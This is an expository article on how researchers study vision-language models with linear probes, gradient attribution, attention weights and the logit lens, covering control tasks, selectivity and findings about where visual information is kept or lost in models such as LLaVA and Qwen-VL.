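# Linear probes and gradient attribution in the analysis of vision-language models

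## How a vision-language model processes an image, and three ways to study it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. These models caption photographs, transcribe documents and answer questions about pictures. In visual question answering, the model receives an image and a question about it and returns an answer, often a single word or short phrase.

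A vision-language model computes many intermediate vectors between receiving an image's pixels and producing an answer, and none of these vectors has an obvious meaning. Researchers can study them with linear probes and gradient attribution. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a property of the image, such as an object's colour, from the vectors. Gradient attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if the vectors changed slightly. Many studies also examine attention weights, which specify how much one position in the model's input sequence draws on each of the others.

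Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a street with a yellow taxi and asked "What colour is the taxi?" If it answers "red", information about the taxi's colour may never have reached the part of the model that processes language, or it may have arrived there and gone unused. The answer alone does not show which failure occurred, a point that *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes with the example of a red traffic light that a model calls green.

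### From pixels to image tokens

Most current models have three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model from 2023 that many interpretability studies still use, has a simple version of this design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, gives its input size as 336 by 336 pixels and its encoder as CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP cuts the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The encoder converts these numbers into a vector and passes all the patches' vectors through its layers, which mix information between patches. By the end, the vector for a patch on the taxi's door may also carry some information about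 the road and the neighbouring cars.

A projector, here a small two-layer network, then converts each vector into the format of the language model's input. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of them, arranged in a 24-by-24 grid (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A taxi that fills a block six patches wide and four high would correspond to 24 tokens.

Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP place a small transformer between them. It condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of tokens, so an image token no longer stands for one patch. To trace an answer back to an image region in such models, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (*MLLMs Know Where to Look*, 2025) had to multiply the language model's attention weights by those of the small transformer. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL keep the grid of patches but make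 it coarser. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one image token.

### Layers, hidden states and the answer's logit

The language model receives a single sequence. In the usual order it begins with some fixed instructions, continues with the image tokens and ends with the question, whose words enter as vectors from a lookup table. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. After each layer every position holds a vector of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer, leaving out normalisation and bias terms, as

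$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $i$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is what position $i$ gathers through attention, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Since a layer adds to the previous hidden state and does not replace it, the hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Information about the taxi's colour that enters with an image token can stay in that sum for many layers, unless a later addition cancels it.

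An attention layer has several heads. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ it can attend to, and these weights sum to one. The head then computes $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a linear transformation of the hidden state at $j$. The weight determines how much $v_j$ contributes to the sum, but not what information $v_j$ contains. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention.

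Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The image therefore enters the residual stream four times, once as input and three times through DeepStack. This complicates probing the early layers, because their hidden states mix what the language model has computed with what the encoder has just supplied.

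The answer comes from the last position in the sequence. There the output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product for a given token is its logit, so the score for "yellow" is

$$z_{\text{yellow}} = e_{\text{yellow}} \cdot h_N^{L}$$

with $N$ the last position, $L$ the last layer and $e_{\text{yellow}}$ the row for that token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and in the simplest setting the model emits the most probable token. Researchers can also apply the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, a technique they call the logit lens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-13B. The probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, then fell away as the capitalised form took over.

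"Yellow" and "yellow" are thus separate tokens with separate logits, so anyone measuring the answer's logit has to choose the token that the model will emit. A wrong choice can distort results on POPE, a standard test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture. Li, Du and colleagues built POPE from yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" (*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that tend to occur alongside those in the picture (the "adversarial" set).

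Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, put 9,000 of these questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3,000 from each set. Every answer began with a capitalised "Yes" or "No" token that includes a preceding space. Comparing the logits of the lower-case forms without a space instead gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.761 on the adversarial set, while a rule that included the emitted forms gave 0.822. POPE's labels also contain mistakes, and model rankings shifted when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected them.

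### Causal masking

Most language models apply a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so $\alpha_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j > i$. The mask suits text generation, where later words do not exist yet. It also prevents image tokens from taking information from a question that follows them, so their hidden states are the same at every layer whether the question concerns the taxi's colour or the number of pedestrians. The model has to pick out the taxi, and its colour rather than its make, at later positions.

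Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced how image information reaches the answer in four LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. In the lowest layers, information about the whole image passed to the positions of the question's words. Information about the relevant objects reached those positions later, around the tenth of 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the combined information moved to the last position. Direct transfer from the image tokens to the last position contributed little. If the taxi question follows this pattern, information about the color yellow passes first to the positions of the question's words and from there to the last position.

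Placing the question before the image changes the image tokens' hidden states. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared these states in Qwen3-VL-8B with those for the same image shown alone. With the question first, the mean cosine similarity was 0.86, and it fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. With the question last, it was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining gap to the system prompt, which precedes the image. Accuracy on NaturalBench, which gives credit only if every question in a group is answered correctly, was lower with the question first (0.270) than with it last (0.351).

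PaliGemma (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) is an exception because it removes the causal mask from the image and the prompt, so image tokens can attend to the question. Findings about LLaVA's image tokens therefore might not apply to PaliGemma's, which may already reflect the question. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a narrower variant, in which image tokens attend to one another in both directions while the text stays causal.

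### Readable, influential and attended

A probe on the taxi's image tokens tests whether the colour can be read from their hidden states. A gradient measures how fast the logit for "yellow" changes as an entry in one of those hidden states changes. An attention weight measures how much a later position draws on a token. If the model uses a causal mask and the image comes before the question, a probe on the image tokens gives the same output for every question, but gradients and attention weights can change with the question.

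A small invented case shows why the measures can disagree. Let the hidden state at one of the taxi's tokens have two entries. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for yellow taxis and −1 for red ones, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 for every image. Let the rest of the model compute

$$z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}} = 3h_2$$

A probe recovers the colour from $h_1$ without error, yet the gradient with respect to $h_1$ is zero. The gradient with respect to $h_2$ is 3, although $h_2$ contains no information about colour. The model assigns a higher score to "yellow" than to "red" for every taxi. Suppose a later attention head gives this token a weight of 0.4 and passes on only $h_2$. Although the weight is large, the head passes on no information about colour.

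A low attention weight also doesn't prove that a token is irrelevant. The last position may give the taxi's tokens almost no weight and still depend on them, because attention in earlier layers has already copied information about the colour into the hidden states of the question's words. If every later position gave the taxi's tokens zero weight in every remaining layer, their hidden states could not affect the answer, but a low weight at one position is much weaker evidence.

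Real models show similar mismatches. Veikherman and colleagues asked models about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs and examined the wrong answers. They estimated that the image tokens contained evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because their probe can be wrong, they also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which depend on an assumption about how the probe responds when an object becomes harder to see. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots. Instructions about direction had a large estimated effect on the model's output but changed its internal representations little.

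Attention weights are better at locating objects than at identifying their properties. Veikherman and colleagues scored each method by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, attention scored 1.00 at separating the object's region from the rest of the image, but only 0.83 at detecting the object's colour, compared with 0.93 for a linear probe. A model can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues measured attention to the region that contained the answer in four models and found it similarly strong whether or not the model answered correctly. *See What You Are Told* (2025) documents "attention sinks", which are image tokens that attract attention even though they are irrelevant to the question.

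Abhinandan and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depend on direct attention to the image. When the question came after the image, the answer position in Qwen3-VL-8B gave the image, on average, up to 9.4% of its attention in any one layer. They then blocked this attention at all 36 layers on a separate set of 250 yes/no pairs, and accuracy did not change. Information from the image could still reach the answer position through the question's words, so the result concerns only the direct link. Accuracy was 0.588 before blocking, which left limited room for a small effect to show.

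How much an image feature influences the answer also depends on the other evidence available to the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and supplied the altered version at only some of the points where the image enters the model. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, altering the image tokens at the input changed 65% to 74% of answers to the new colour, while altering the features that enter at later layers changed none. On synthetic shapes with striped patterns, however, the later features switched 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred, even though those features were identical in both conditions.

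### What access each method needs

Probes require recorded hidden states and a set of labelled images. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recorded hidden states from the output of each layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It captured attention with forward hooks, which are short functions that copy a component's output while the model runs.

Attention weights can be harder to obtain than hidden states because fast implementations often discard the matrix of weights. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) had to use a slower "eager" mode to measure them. In some recent models, most layers have no such matrix. Qwen3.5, for example, uses linear attention in three of every four layers (*V-CoLA*, 2026), and these layers carry image information forward in a recurrent state, according to *Just MLPs* (2026).

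Of the three methods, gradient attribution requires the most, because researchers need the model's parameters and a backward pass, in which software works back from the chosen logit through the layers using stored or recomputed intermediate results.

Commercial interfaces typically return text and at most the probabilities of some output tokens. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested GPT-4o only through its inputs and outputs. Its accuracy on questions about small text rose from 65.8% to 75.6% when they added an enlarged crop of the relevant region. Their attention maps come from BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, whose weights are public. A company can apply all of these methods to its own models, but outside researchers depend on open weights and mostly choose small models because of the cost. Most published evidence therefore concerns models of about 3 to 12 billion parameters.

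## How linear probes are trained and checked

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), reports that researchers used probes on word vectors in 2015 and on image classifiers in 2016. Probes are simple to apply, but their accuracy is easy to misread. A high score may come from the data or from the probe itself, and a low score may come from the choice of hidden states.

### From labelled images to a test score

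A probing experiment starts with a property that has definite values, such as a taxi's colour, and images labelled for it. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make sets of images that differ in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian is present. In ordinary photographs, pedestrians tend to appear with pavements and shop fronts, so a probe could score well by detecting those instead.

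The researchers then run the model on every image without changing its parameters and save the hidden state $h$ from a chosen layer and position. Some entries of $h$ vary much more than others. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore standardised each entry $k$, a step that they say most earlier work omitted:

$$\tilde h_k = \frac{h_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the entry's mean and standard deviation over the training images only. Standardising makes fitting more reliable and layers easier to compare. It does not change which classes a linear probe can separate, because the probe's weights can compensate for the rescaling.

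The probe turns the standardised state into a probability for each class:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\tilde h + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per class, so a probe that classifies four colours from a hidden state of 2,048 entries has 8,192 weights, plus four bias terms in $b$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels, often with a penalty on large weights. For a numerical property such as distance, researchers drop the softmax and fit a linear regression.

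A probe's accuracy on its training images is weak evidence that the states encode the property being probed, because a linear classifier with 2,048 entries per state can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 images, including a random one. Theodoridis and colleagues used 400 images per class for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, at each of several distances from the camera. They chose the learning rate by validation accuracy and took the test images from a simulated town absent from the training set. They also applied probes trained on simulated pedestrians to real photographs, and in most cases the probes still worked well.

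### Which hidden states to use

A probe needs one vector per image, but LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens at every layer, so researchers usually average their vectors. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaVA-NeXT-7B and trained probes to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The probes performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features of dedicated image encoders.

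Averaging is less suitable for small objects. If the taxi fills 24 of the 576 tokens, the average is

$$\bar h = \tfrac{1}{24}\,\bar h_{\text{taxi}} + \tfrac{23}{24}\,\bar h_{\text{rest}}$$

and differences between backgrounds can swamp the difference between a yellow taxi and a red one. The average also discards the arrangement of the tokens. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether probes could tell which of a truck's two indicator lights was on. They reported accuracy corrected for chance,

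$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the observed accuracy and $c$ the chance rate, with negative values set to zero. For averaged vectors from the image encoder, the result was close to zero. They then averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors. For trucks five metres away, corrected accuracy reached about 85% in Ovis2.5-2B and 73% in Qwen3-VL-2B. The encoders had kept the information, and averaging had removed it.

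A probe on a single patch preserves location, but the researcher has to know where the object is. Even then, a patch on a taxi's windscreen may reveal little about the colour of its paint. A successful probe also doesn't show that the information came from that part of the image, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

If the model uses a causal mask and the image comes first, probes on image tokens also miss anything the model computes only after processing the question. States at the question's words can contain these results, but they also reflect the wording. If most questions about taxis have the answer "yellow", a probe on these states can score well without any visual information. Training a probe on the same questions without images would show how well the wording alone predicts the answer.

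After the final normalisation, only a linear map separates the last prompt token's state from the logits, so Theodoridis and colleagues argue that information which is not linearly readable there cannot influence the answer. But the last token may contain little about properties that the question does not mention. If a probe finds no colour information there after a question about the number of pedestrians, the image tokens may still contain it. Theodoridis and colleagues joined the last token's state to the average of the image tokens, which lets a probe use information from either part but leaves unclear which one supplied it.

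### Control tasks and selectivity

Suppose researchers have 2,000 photographs of taxis, 500 in each of four colours, and hold out 400 for testing, 100 of each colour. A probe on the averaged image tokens classifies the colour correctly in 360 of the 400 test photographs, an accuracy of 90%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers now assign each car model a random colour and use it as the label for every photograph of that model, whatever the taxi's real colour. Most models appear in both the training and the test set. A second probe of the same kind is trained on these labels and gets 108 of the 400 right, or 27%, which is within sampling error of chance. The selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's, or 90 − 27 = 63 percentage points. If the second probe had scored 80%, the selectivity would be only 10 points. A probe that can memorise a label for each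 car model might also reach 90% on the real colours if most models came in only one colour.

This false labelling is a control task. Hewitt and Liang developed the method for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors that ELMo, an early model, produces for words in context. For the control, they assigned each word a random tag and used the same tag in every sentence. A probe could predict these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

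Such a control must assign its random labels to something that recurs across training and test photographs. If every photograph received its own random colour, any probe would score near 25% on unseen photographs, however much it had memorised, so control accuracy would not measure its capacity to memorise.

Even a well-built control can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. Hidden states can contain the information needed to predict random labels. In the taxi example, image tokens may make the car model easy to read, and even a linear probe could then learn the false colours.

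*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure accounts for how complex a probe must be as well as how accurate it is.

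Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, tested whether its probes were only detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better than the shuffled control. A similar shuffle would suit image tokens, because a probe for blue sky could beat chance just by detecting that a patch is near the top of a photograph.

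### Linear and multilayer probes

A multilayer probe passes the hidden state through one or more extra layers before classifying it. With one hidden layer and without bias terms, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ sets negative values to zero. Such a probe can find patterns that a linear one misses. Suppose two entries of the hidden state have the same sign for yellow taxis and opposite signs for red ones, with all four combinations equally common. No weighted sum of the two entries separates the colours well, but a small multilayer probe can do so perfectly.

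That flexibility also makes memorisation easier, as Hewitt and Liang's results for parts of speech show.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units restored some of the selectivity. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not consistently restore selectivity. The linear probe still scored 71.2% on random tags, far above chance, so linearity does not prevent memorisation.

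Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe on both tasks.

For most studies of vision-language models, a linear probe is more useful than a complex one because it better tests whether the model has put information into an accessible form. A powerful enough probe could learn to recognise taxis from the pixels alone, since they already contain all the information about the image that the model can use. For measuring how much information a hidden state contains, however, Belinkov reports an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate.

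### One model, two positions

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) got very different results from probes at two positions. They trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to generate extra vectors, called latent tokens, after processing the image and before answering. The training pulled these vectors towards the visual features of the relevant image region. The probes predicted the correct letter, A to D, for 191 questions from V*Bench, which tests whether models can find small details in cluttered pictures. Because the set was small, they used five-fold cross-validation, training the probes on four fifths of the questions and testing them on the remaining fifth in rotation.

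At the hidden state that produces the answer, probe accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 69.1% across the five variants and correlated strongly with their accuracy on V*Bench (r = 0.98). At the latent token that the model feeds back into its own input, probe accuracy ranged from 32.5% to 41.9% and correlated only weakly with V*Bench accuracy (r = 0.20). Five variants are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval for the first correlation ran from 0.69 to 0.99.

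The close match at the answer position is unsurprising, because the output layer computes the model's answer from the state at that position. Zhang, Fang and Liang argue that general competence cannot explain the match, since the latent-token probe did not follow accuracy and the latent tokens' similarity to their visual targets fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.94). These results show that not every internal measurement follows accuracy, but the latent-token result is still more informative than the answer-position result.

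The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on the baseline. The paper gives chance as 25%, but always choosing A would score 37%, because the correct answer was A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. At the latent token, only one variant's probe beat 37%, which supports the paper's conclusion that the latent tokens do not carry the answer. The probes could still have missed a weak signal, because each had only about 150 training questions for a state with 2,048 entries.

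In the random-label control, selectivity was above 25 points at the answer position and below 10 at the latent token. The control could not measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because each question received its own random letter and memorised labels could not help with unseen questions.

Accuracy can also conceal poor probability estimates. A probe's cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to correct labels, gives a lower bound on the information about label $Y$ in state $h$:

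$$I(h;Y) \geq H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}$$

On V*Bench, the entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$, was 1.267 nats (a unit of information). One variant's probe was 66.0% accurate at the answer position, but its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats, higher than $H(Y)$, so the bound fell below zero. This means that the probe's probabilities were worse overall than the plain frequencies of the four letters.

### Perfect scores at every layer

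A probe can also be too accurate to be useful. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models trained on images and text handle text-only tasks. They trained probes on Chameleon-7B to distinguish 250 sets of directions for walking around a grid from 250 logical expressions. Given all 4,096 entries of the last prompt token's state, the probe scored 100% at each of the 32 layers. The directions use words such as "left" and "forward", while the expressions use "True" and "and". This is a form of leakage, in which something other than the property of interest gives away the label. Because every layer had a perfect score, the results could not show which layers handle spatial reasoning.

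The team then gave the probe a single number, the projection $h \cdot v$ of the state onto a direction $v$ that separates text tokens from image tokens. The probe's average accuracy was 94% in layers 0 to 6, 98% in layers 7 to 15 and 68% in later layers. These results narrowed the search to the first half of the model but did not identify layer 5, where removing the direction harmed answers about the walks the most.

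Comparison with random directions weakens the result further. At best, the chosen direction scored 1.45 standard deviations above the average of 22 random ones. In layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions distinguished the two tasks with 82.5% accuracy on average, compared with 54.0% for the chosen direction. The tasks differed so much in vocabulary that almost any direction could distinguish them. Even so, removing the chosen direction from that model strongly affected its answers.

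A better test used only the walking directions, and the probes predicted whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the starting point. A program that followed each set of directions supplied exact labels. Probe accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 90.4% across ten model configurations, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common label. Because the labels were unbalanced, the team also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class and is 50% by chance. In Chameleon-7B, balanced accuracy was 80.7%, compared with a plain accuracy of 84.2%.

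Even in this test, the probe may have relied on simple cues such as how often the word "backward" appears. In eight of the ten configurations, the best layer for the ahead-or-behind question was the embedding layer, which is at the start of the model, before the model could have followed the instructions step by step.

Reporting only the best layer's accuracy also inflates the result. If 32 independent probes with no useful information were each tested on 100 images with four equally common classes, their average accuracy would be 25%, but the best would be expected to score about 34%. With a probe for each of 576 patches at each of 32 layers, the best would exceed 40% by chance. Real layers and patches are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer or patch on validation images and reporting its accuracy on a separate test set avoids the problem.

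### Why decodability does not show use

None of these checks resolves Belinkov's main objection to probing, which is that a probe can show that a property is decodable without showing that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe after the model, on a different task, and the probe's score doesn't depend on the model's answers. In the earlier example, the taxi's colour was decodable but had no effect on the logits.

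Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained language models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' hidden states. The same is likely true of vision-language models, whose image encoders learn general-purpose features before anyone asks a particular question.

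In Emu3, one of the ten configurations that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, a probe recovered whether the walker ended ahead or behind with 90.4% accuracy, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the same items correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but does not use it. But if the probe relied on word counts, the model may never have computed the walker's position. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that alter the hidden states. Belinkov's review cites some such experiments that found that models use the properties probes detect, and others that found that they do not always use them.

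### Reading image tokens with the logit lens

Probes also need labelled data and a separate classifier at each layer, which Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) describe as the method's main drawback in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. The logit lens needs neither, because the model's own output matrix replaces the trained $W$. Applied to an image token, it shows which words in the vocabulary rank highest, and it cannot memorise labels because it is not trained.

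Veikherman and colleagues applied the lens to image tokens from a photograph of a plate. The top-ranked tokens were uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers onwards they included "plate", "white" and "round". The researchers did not have to choose shape or colour as targets in advance, as they would have with a probe.

The lens can only show what words in the vocabulary can express, and only if the output matrix can convert the hidden state. *LatentLens* (2026) measured the share of image tokens for which the lens gave interpretable words, using models that combined different language models and image encoders. In the lower layers, the share was below 25% for every model. It rose to between 60% and 80% in two late layers of the models based on OLMo, but three other combinations showed no comparable rise. Many tokens that the lens could not interpret resembled the hidden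 states of words in context, so an unreadable result does not mean that the token lacks meaning.

The lens can also give misleading results in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied it to layers 26 to 28 of a vision-language model and found that image patches often produced commas, "a" or "in". After a component associated with text in general was removed, the same patches produced words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". A linear probe could have learned to ignore that component, but the lens cannot adjust to it.

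## What probes find about where visual information is represented

To find where a model loses visual information or fails to use it, researchers train similar probes at successive points between the image encoder and the position that produces the answer. Probes can usually decode simple properties of large, nearby objects deep into the model, sometimes at the last position, even when the model answers wrongly. Results are less consistent for distant objects and relations between objects.

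### The image encoder

Theodoridis and colleagues tested six models with under 4 billion parameters on their simulated traffic scenes. Two were differently trained versions of VST-3B. In the first layers of the encoder, probes on averaged vectors could not detect whether a pedestrian was present. By the middle-to-late layers, they were almost perfectly accurate at distances of 5 to 20 metres but less accurate at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, and a traffic barrel measured 34 by 43. The probes did worse on barrels, which may also be rarer in the models' training data.

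Orientation was much harder to decode. Probes on averaged vectors barely distinguished pedestrians walking left from those walking right, at any stage of any of the six models. When the left and right parts of the image were averaged separately, probes recovered some information about the orientation of pedestrians five metres away from the middle encoder layers of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B. Probes on the same two models did well on bicycles at short range, but their accuracy was close to chance from 20 metres onwards.

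Scatter plots allow a cleaner test because the exact coordinates are known. For *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) drew plots with up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number coordinates. They trained probes on 1,200 images to predict the coordinates of a named shape, such as the red square, and tested them on 400 images with combinations of x and y that were not in the training set. The probes scored 100% on the encoders of LLaMA-3.2-11B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-14B.

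These probes had a large advantage over probes on averaged vectors because they received the vectors of all patches joined end to end. For LLaMA-3.2, this meant 1,601 vectors of 1,280 entries, or just over two million numbers. Because the probe has separate weights for each patch, it can learn that red-square features in a certain column of patches mean x = 3. The perfect score therefore shows that the encoder preserved the location of each shape, but not that it computed coordinates.

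In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter probe that reads one patch at a time. Their images are simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-8B, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma3-4B for comparison. They probed eleven properties. Four concern node A: its colour, shape, and the number of arrows entering and leaving it. Five concern the link between A and B: the arrow's colour, style, existence and direction, and whether a path of two arrows leads from one to the other. The last two are the number of nodes labelled A and the total number of arrows.

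In Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, the node properties and the counts became more decodable with depth. The node properties were decodable mainly from patches near node A, and when the researchers moved the node, the decodable patches moved with it. By the later layers, the counts were decodable from almost every patch, including blank background. Probe accuracy for the five link properties stayed close to chance even at the best patch.

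Despite that last result, the encoder may still have kept the information about the arrows. An arrow's direction depends on which node is A, which is B and where the arrowhead lies. These can be several patches apart, so a probe on one patch cannot combine them. The same problem affected the truck's indicator lights in the traffic scenes, which a probe could read from two averaged vectors but not from one.

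In LLaVA-1.5-7B, probes were more accurate on background patches than on a node's own patches, even when predicting that node's properties. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that blank patches have little content of their own, which leaves room for information from elsewhere in the image. A probe trained only on an object's patches could therefore underestimate what such a model represents.

### The projector and the image tokens

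The projector seldom removes much visual information. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made synthetic videos of one object moving left, right, up or down, and gave them to LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model that takes video frames as input. A linear probe recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the encoder's output, 96.5% from the projector's output and 98.1% from the image tokens inside the language model, compared with 25% by chance. The test videos used start and end points that the probe had not seen in training, so it could not rely on memorised positions.

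However, the encoder's output covers all the sampled frames, so a linear probe that receives them together can compare the object's early and late positions itself. The 99.8% figure is therefore good evidence that the encoder preserved the object's position in each frame, but weaker evidence that the model had represented motion by that stage.

On the diagrams, probe accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B was nearly the same at the language model's input as at the end of the encoder, and both the accuracy and the set of readable patches changed little over the language model's layers. Rajaram and colleagues likewise found that the ImageNet category of a photograph could be decoded from averaged image tokens throughout LLaVA-NeXT-7B, although erasing those tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions.

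In InternVL3.5-2B, however, Theodoridis and colleagues found that the projector was a strong bottleneck for orientation. For counts, probe accuracy also dipped at the projectors of InternVL3.5-2B and Ovis2.5-2B, but it recovered and then improved inside the language model. Because the language model in both systems receives image information only through the projector, the information that allowed accuracy to recover must have passed through it in a form that a linear probe on averaged vectors could not read.

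Tartaglini and colleagues locate the main bottleneck for scatter plots in this handover from encoder to language model. In LLaMA-3.2, the language model receives the encoder's features through separate cross-attention layers, placed at intervals, rather than as image tokens in its input sequence. Probe accuracy for coordinates jumped after the first of these layers and kept rising, but stayed below the encoder's 100%. In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy fell sharply in the language model and did not recover, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high.

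The probes in the language model use activations at the positions of the prompt's words, while those in the encoder use every image patch, which makes the comparison less direct. The fall in accuracy may reflect how little visual information the model copied from the image to the words, as well as any information lost in the projector.

A test without probes supports the view that the models fail to extract coordinates the encoder has preserved. When the team wrote the correct coordinates into the models' reasoning and let them continue, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did substantially better on most of the basic tasks, so poor arithmetic does not explain most of their errors. When LLaMA-3.2 had to list the coordinates itself, its accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. InternVL3, whose language-model probes had done best, listed them almost perfectly.

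Missing coordinates do not explain every failure. On tasks such as judging a correlation among 16 to 128 points, supplying the correct coordinates made all three models perform worse. The bottleneck also does not affect every model. On questions about the position of a single point, LLaVA-OneVision scored 41.9%, while GPT-5 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%.

### The question's words and the last position

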